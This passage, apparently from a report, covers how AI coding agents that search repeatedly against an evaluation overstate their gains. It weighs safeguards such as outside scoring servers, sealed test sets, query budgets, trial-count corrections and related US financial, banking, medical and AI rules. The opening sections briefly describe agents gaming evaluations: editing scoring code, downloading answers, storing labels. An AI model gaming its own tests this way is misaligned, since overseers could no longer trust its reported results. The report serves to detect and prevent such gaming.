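If a separate server holds the answers and runs the scoring code, the agent cannot train on the answers, replace the dataset, or keep a program that scores well only because of a bug the agent wrote into the scoring code. In the invented run, a reader would then know that the final program scored 1.2 points higher on the cases it was supposed to answer.

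Besides the need for a server, the main drawback is that the agent can no longer study its mistakes on the evaluation cases. Kim and Park's pipeline relies on this kind of error analysis, so it would need a second labelled set for that purpose.

An agent may still find the answers elsewhere, as AIRA2 did when it downloaded a public dataset, so the auditor has to check its internet access as well as its file permissions. She can also test for stored labels by mixing 200 deliberately mislabelled cases into the evaluation set and leaving them out of the score, much as *The More You Automate, the Less You See* does with flipped labels. A program that is right 90% of the time should match about 10% of the false labels, while one that has stored the labels will match nearly all of them.

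An evaluation server does not fix a badly chosen score. Amazon's agent could not edit its scoring code, but it still produced a useless hierarchy of books.

### Separate data for search, selection and one final test

In the strictest version of this requirement, the agent searches on one dataset, the laboratory picks among the finalists on a second, and someone scores the winner on a third, so that luck on the first two doesn't raise the final score.

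The sealed test is the most informative item for the invented run. Its result supports a real improvement, probably between 0.16 and 1.04 points, and the best estimate of 0.6 points is half the advertised gain. The test doesn't measure the optimism gap precisely. If both sets have the same standard error, the gap is 0.6 ± 0.62 points, so the two results could differ by chance. The test also doesn't show whether any individual change helped. If the agent kept 12 changes, they contribute 0.05 points each on average, far too little to detect with 10,000 cases.

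A sealed test set requires labelled data that some projects do not have. Kim and Park advise acknowledging the risk of overfitting as a limitation when a separate test set is not feasible. Their search reduced the errors on 592 videos from 28 to 12. If they had sealed a fifth of the videos, they could have expected about three fewer errors on those 118. If the old and new systems disagreed on 4% of videos, the standard error of that difference would have been about two, so the test could easily have missed a real gain.

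When data is scarce, the selection set is the easiest part to drop. In AIRA2, choosing the submission on unseen data gave about the same result as choosing it on the search data. Dropping the sealed set would remove the only unbiased estimate in the report.

Splitting the data into a search set and a sealed test set fails if near-copies of the same case appear in both, or if the laboratory opens the sealed set, dislikes the result and resumes the search. An auditor can check for the first problem by looking for duplicates and for people who appear in both sets. To guard against the second, an outside custodian can hold the sealed answers and accept only one program, along with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to it.

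### A fixed budget of queries and feedback

A budget limits how much the agent can learn about particular evaluation cases. The laboratory sets the number of queries in advance and decides whether each reply is a full score or only "better" or "not better". Bertran and colleagues' agents did no worse with the shorter replies, so a budget may hinder the search very little, although a tight limit on queries could end the search before it finds a good program.

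The formal guarantee is too loose to be useful for the invented run. With 200 one-bit replies, the description-length bound on the error is 8.4 points. If the agent was also limited to seven improvements, the bound is 4.0 points, still more than three times the gain. REUSE's error budget gives a tighter guarantee by testing each promotion separately, but the threshold for promotion rises as promotions accumulate.

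Limiting the number of evaluations on the sealed set is far more useful. If the laboratory tested only one program on that set, a program with no real improvement would have about a 0.004 probability of scoring at least this well. If the laboratory tested 20 finalists and reported the best, the Bonferroni correction raises that probability to 0.08, which no longer passes the 5% test.

An auditor can compare the server's record of requests with the ledger. She also needs to know who made each request, because several agents can share what they learn and one agent can use several accounts.

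### The raw result, the trial count and a corrected figure

Without a sealed set, the laboratory would have to correct the 1.2-point gain for the number of trials. K(200) is 2.77, so if all 200 candidates were equally good and their measured gains were independent, luck would add about 0.6 points to the winner's measured gain. If the gains had a correlation of 0.5, luck would add about 0.4 points. The corrected gain would therefore be between 0.6 and 0.8 points, close to the result on the sealed set.

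This agreement is partly due to how the example was set up. If some candidates were much better than others, luck would play a smaller part and the correction would be too large. If the agent fitted its changes to the evaluation cases, the correction would be too small. A report should state the assumed correlation so that an auditor with the ledger can recalculate the figure and readers can try other values. The calculation takes little work once a ledger exists, but its result will be wrong if the count is wrong.

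Laboratories and journals would also have to accept "no discovery" as a result. Otherwise a researcher whose search finds nothing has a reason to keep searching until something passes. Before starting the runs, Gençay committed to accepting a finding that a correction inside the search made no measurable difference. An auditor can check the date of such a commitment and the number of null results a journal publishes.

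If laboratories don't publish null results, the published gains will be too large on average, even when the tests are sealed. Suppose many laboratories each test a program with a true gain of 0.2 points on 10,000 sealed cases. About one in seven would measure a gain above 0.44 points and pass, and those would report an average gain of 0.55 points, nearly three times the true gain. A reader can take the 0.6 in the invented run at face value only if the laboratory would also have published a failure.

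### Replication on newly collected data

New cases can reveal problems that a random split hides, such as a program that has adapted to one hospital's scanner or one group of users. If the cases were collected after the language model's training ended, the model also cannot have seen the test answers during training.

In the invented run, both datasets come from the same insurer's past claims, so the 0.6-point gain doesn't show how large the gain would be at another insurer or on next year's claims. A replication on new claims might settle that, but it would have to be large. If the true gain on new claims is also 0.6 points, a replication with 10,000 claims has about a 75% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 18,000 claims.

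This makes replication the most expensive of the six, and its results are easy to misread. Harder cases can lower every program's accuracy without any overfitting, as happened with the new ImageNet test set. A replication should therefore score the old and new programs on the same new cases. An auditor would check that the team froze the program before collecting the data and that someone without a stake in the result chose and labelled the cases.

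### What US law requires of a backtest

Financial regulators have faced part of this problem for years. The marketing rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with which US investment advisers have had to comply since November 2022, covers "hypothetical performance", meaning results that none of the adviser's portfolios actually achieved. Backtests fall under this definition. An adviser may advertise one only under three conditions:

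1. The adviser has policies to ensure that the backtest is relevant to the likely finances and goals of its intended audience.
2. The audience receives enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions behind it.
3. The audience receives enough information to understand its risks and limitations. Investors in private funds need only receive an offer of this information.

In practice, the first condition generally rules out advertising backtests to the general public.

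The SEC's reasons for the rule closely match the case for counting trials. It warned that an adviser can generate thousands of model portfolios and advertise only the best, and it cited Bailey and colleagues' 2014 paper on overfitting. It also said that an adviser who generated dozens of other results under different assumptions should disclose this as a limitation. But the rule does not require an exact count of trials, a corrected Sharpe ratio, a sealed test, or enough detail for a reader to reproduce the backtest.

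Enforcement has concentrated on misleading assumptions and unsuitable audiences. The SEC brought its first case under the rule in August 2023, against Titan Global Capital Management (CFA Institute, *SEC Marketing Rule*, 2026). Titan had advertised an annualized return of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy by assuming that the strategy's first three weeks of performance would continue for a year. The firm paid more than $1 million. A month later, the SEC (2023) announced settlements with nine advisers who had put hypothetical performance on their public websites without the required policies. They paid $850,000 in total, and two had also failed to keep copies of their advertisements.

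Five more firms paid fines in 2024 for lacking the audience policies (Almazora, 2026, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes another 2024 case, in which an adviser paid $430,000 and had to review its policies on hypothetical performance (*SEC Cracks Down on Marketing Rule Violations*). An adviser with the right policies and audience could still show the best of 1,000 backtests, as long as the description did not mislead.

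A trial ledger would fit most naturally into the SEC's recordkeeping rule. That rule requires advisers to keep the documents that support an advertised return, but it does not expressly cover backtests they never advertised. The SEC's 2026 agenda includes a possible revision of the rule, according to Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda*, but nothing suggests that the revision would require advisers to keep records of discarded trials.

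In October 2026, the SEC approved a change that lets brokers show projected and targeted returns to suitable investors. FINRA, the industry body that regulates brokers, took the conditions almost word for word from the SEC's marketing rule, a lawyer told Almazora. Brokers must keep records of where each projection came from, but FINRA dropped a proposed requirement that projections have a reasonable basis. Bartmann, Grossetti and colleagues note in a legal briefing that the proposal covered only forward-looking figures, not backtests.

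### Bank models

For 15 years, the main US guidance on banks' statistical models was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance describes testing models on cases and periods not used to build them. It also describes "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes.

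These practices resemble the separation of data and, more loosely, outside scoring. The guidance also describes an inventory of models in development or use, but does not mention the number of versions a bank tried. A bank that chose a credit model from 200 candidates could list it as a single entry.

SR 26-2 is also weaker than a requirement. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor control of models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. Apparently, an ordinary credit model would remain covered even if an agent designed it, but the agent itself would not be covered. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced that the regulators planned to ask for public comment on the excluded systems.

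### Clinical trials and medical AI

Medicine has the strictest rules about declaring a test in advance. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials unless researchers registered them before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to register the main outcome they will measure and generally to post the results, whatever they are, within a year of finishing. In this report's terms, researchers must open the ledger before the experiment and report "no discovery" if that is the result.

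Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when registration was standard. Registration makes it harder to choose a favourable outcome after seeing the results, which may explain much of the drop. Other changes, such as better standard care, could also have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit.

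Sponsors of clinical trials often missed the legal deadline for reporting results when nobody enforced it. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of about 4,200 trials covered by the US rules. A duty to publish failed searches would probably need a regulator or journal to check compliance.

Registration works better for one planned test than for 200 experiments whose designs depend on earlier results. A laboratory could instead register the whole search, specifying the number of trials, the rule for choosing the winner and the sealed test used to evaluate the winner.

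The closest match to the six requirements is a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It concerns software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans, and the FDA first issued it in 2012. A manufacturer that wants to reuse test data should take several precautions:

- It draws the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time.
- It limits how many times it uses any one case.
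- It keeps the cases from the software's developers, who learn only summary results.
- It logs every use of the data, including who used it, under what conditions and with what result.

Together, these cover outside scoring, a query budget, a partial ledger and a supply of new data. They do not include a correction for the number of trials and, as guidance, are not legally binding.

FDA scientists have also studied how to reuse test data safely. In 2021, Alexej Gossmann and colleagues adapted Thresholdout to the area under the ROC curve, a common measure in medical diagnosis. It is the probability that a program ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. In 2022, Jean Feng and colleagues, several of them at the FDA, tested a series of software updates on the same data. Their methods passed unused error budget on to later tests and accounted for similarity between updates. In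 their experiments, these methods approved substantially more good updates than earlier corrections did, while controlling the rate of bad approvals.

### Rules for AI research and frontier models

Machine learning conferences ask for parts of the ledger. NeurIPS, one of the largest, uses a checklist to ask authors how they split their data and chose their settings, and whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example because of failed runs. AAAI uses one to ask how many values of each setting the authors tried. Authors can answer "no" to these questions, and neither conference requires a corrected result or a sealed test. A count of values per setting would also miss most of what a coding agent does, because the agent rewrites programs as well as tuning them.

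Rules for the most capable AI models are not aimed at overfitting from repeated testing. The US standards agency NIST published a voluntary risk management framework in 2023 that recommends documenting test sets and involving assessors who did not build the system. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to rigorous, reproducible evaluations of serious risks, with independent outside evaluators in many cases. Neither requires developers to count trials or correct results for the number run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to count trials, use each test set only once or correct their results.

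| Rule or guidance | Closest match among the six | What is missing | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC marketing rule | Disclosure that other backtests exist, where relevant | Exact count, correction, sealed test | Yes |
| US bank guidance SR 26-2 | Separate test data, independent review | Count of candidates | No |
| Clinical trial registration | Plan filed in advance, null results reported | A way to count adaptive trials | Yes, for many trials |
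| FDA guidance on scan-reading software | Hidden data, limited reuse, access log | Correction for trials | No |
| NeurIPS and AAAI checklists | Partial record of trials | Complete ledger, sealed test | Authors must answer, but may answer "no" |
| NIST framework and EU code | Independent evaluators | Count of trials, correction | No for NIST; yes for those who sign the code |
| California and New York laws | None of the six directly | All six | Yes |

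The gap matters for safety tests as well as for performance. A developer could retrain a model repeatedly, run the same safety test each time and release the first version that passes. That version could have passed partly by luck, and a reader who sees only the last result cannot tell how many versions failed.

### Would mandatory corrections do more harm than good?

One objection to mandatory corrections is that they reject real gains. Suppose a laboratory has no sealed data and its agent finds a program with a true gain of 0.6 points after 200 trials. With the invented run's 10,000 cases and 5% disagreement, an uncorrected test at the 5% level would detect that gain 85% of the time, compared with 21% after a Bonferroni correction for 200 trials.

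The correction also gives laboratories a reason to undercount their trials. A measured gain of 0.6 points, with a p-value of about 0.004, fails if the laboratory reports 200 trials but passes if it reports ten. An honest laboratory could therefore lose a result that a dishonest one could present as having survived correction. The rule is only as reliable as the record of trials, so it works best when the scoring server counts them. Less severe corrections, such as those of Feng and colleagues, reject fewer real gains but still need an honest count. A regulator could also require laboratories to publish the corrected figure without making it a condition for approval, which would weaken the incentive to undercount.

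Supporters of sealed tests reply that a single-use test needs no trial count, as explained earlier for held-out market data. In the invented run, the p-value on the sealed test is 0.004 whether the agent ran 200 trials or 20,000, so nobody gains by hiding failed trials.

This works only while each test set is used once. A laboratory that finishes one search a week would need 520,000 fresh sealed cases a year to give each winner its own 10,000. If it reuses one set instead, it must again count tests, but only the final ones. The Bonferroni correction requires a gain of about 0.63 points for 20 final tests, compared with 0.94 for all 4,000 trials behind them. A custodian who opens the data can also record 20 final tests far more easily than an auditor can reconstruct 4,000 experiments. The correction still assumes that the results of earlier final tests did not shape later programs, so the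 laboratory should also replace the cases regularly, as the FDA recommends.

An investor choosing a trading strategy seldom has such data, so she must rely on the trial count or invest a small amount at first and wait.
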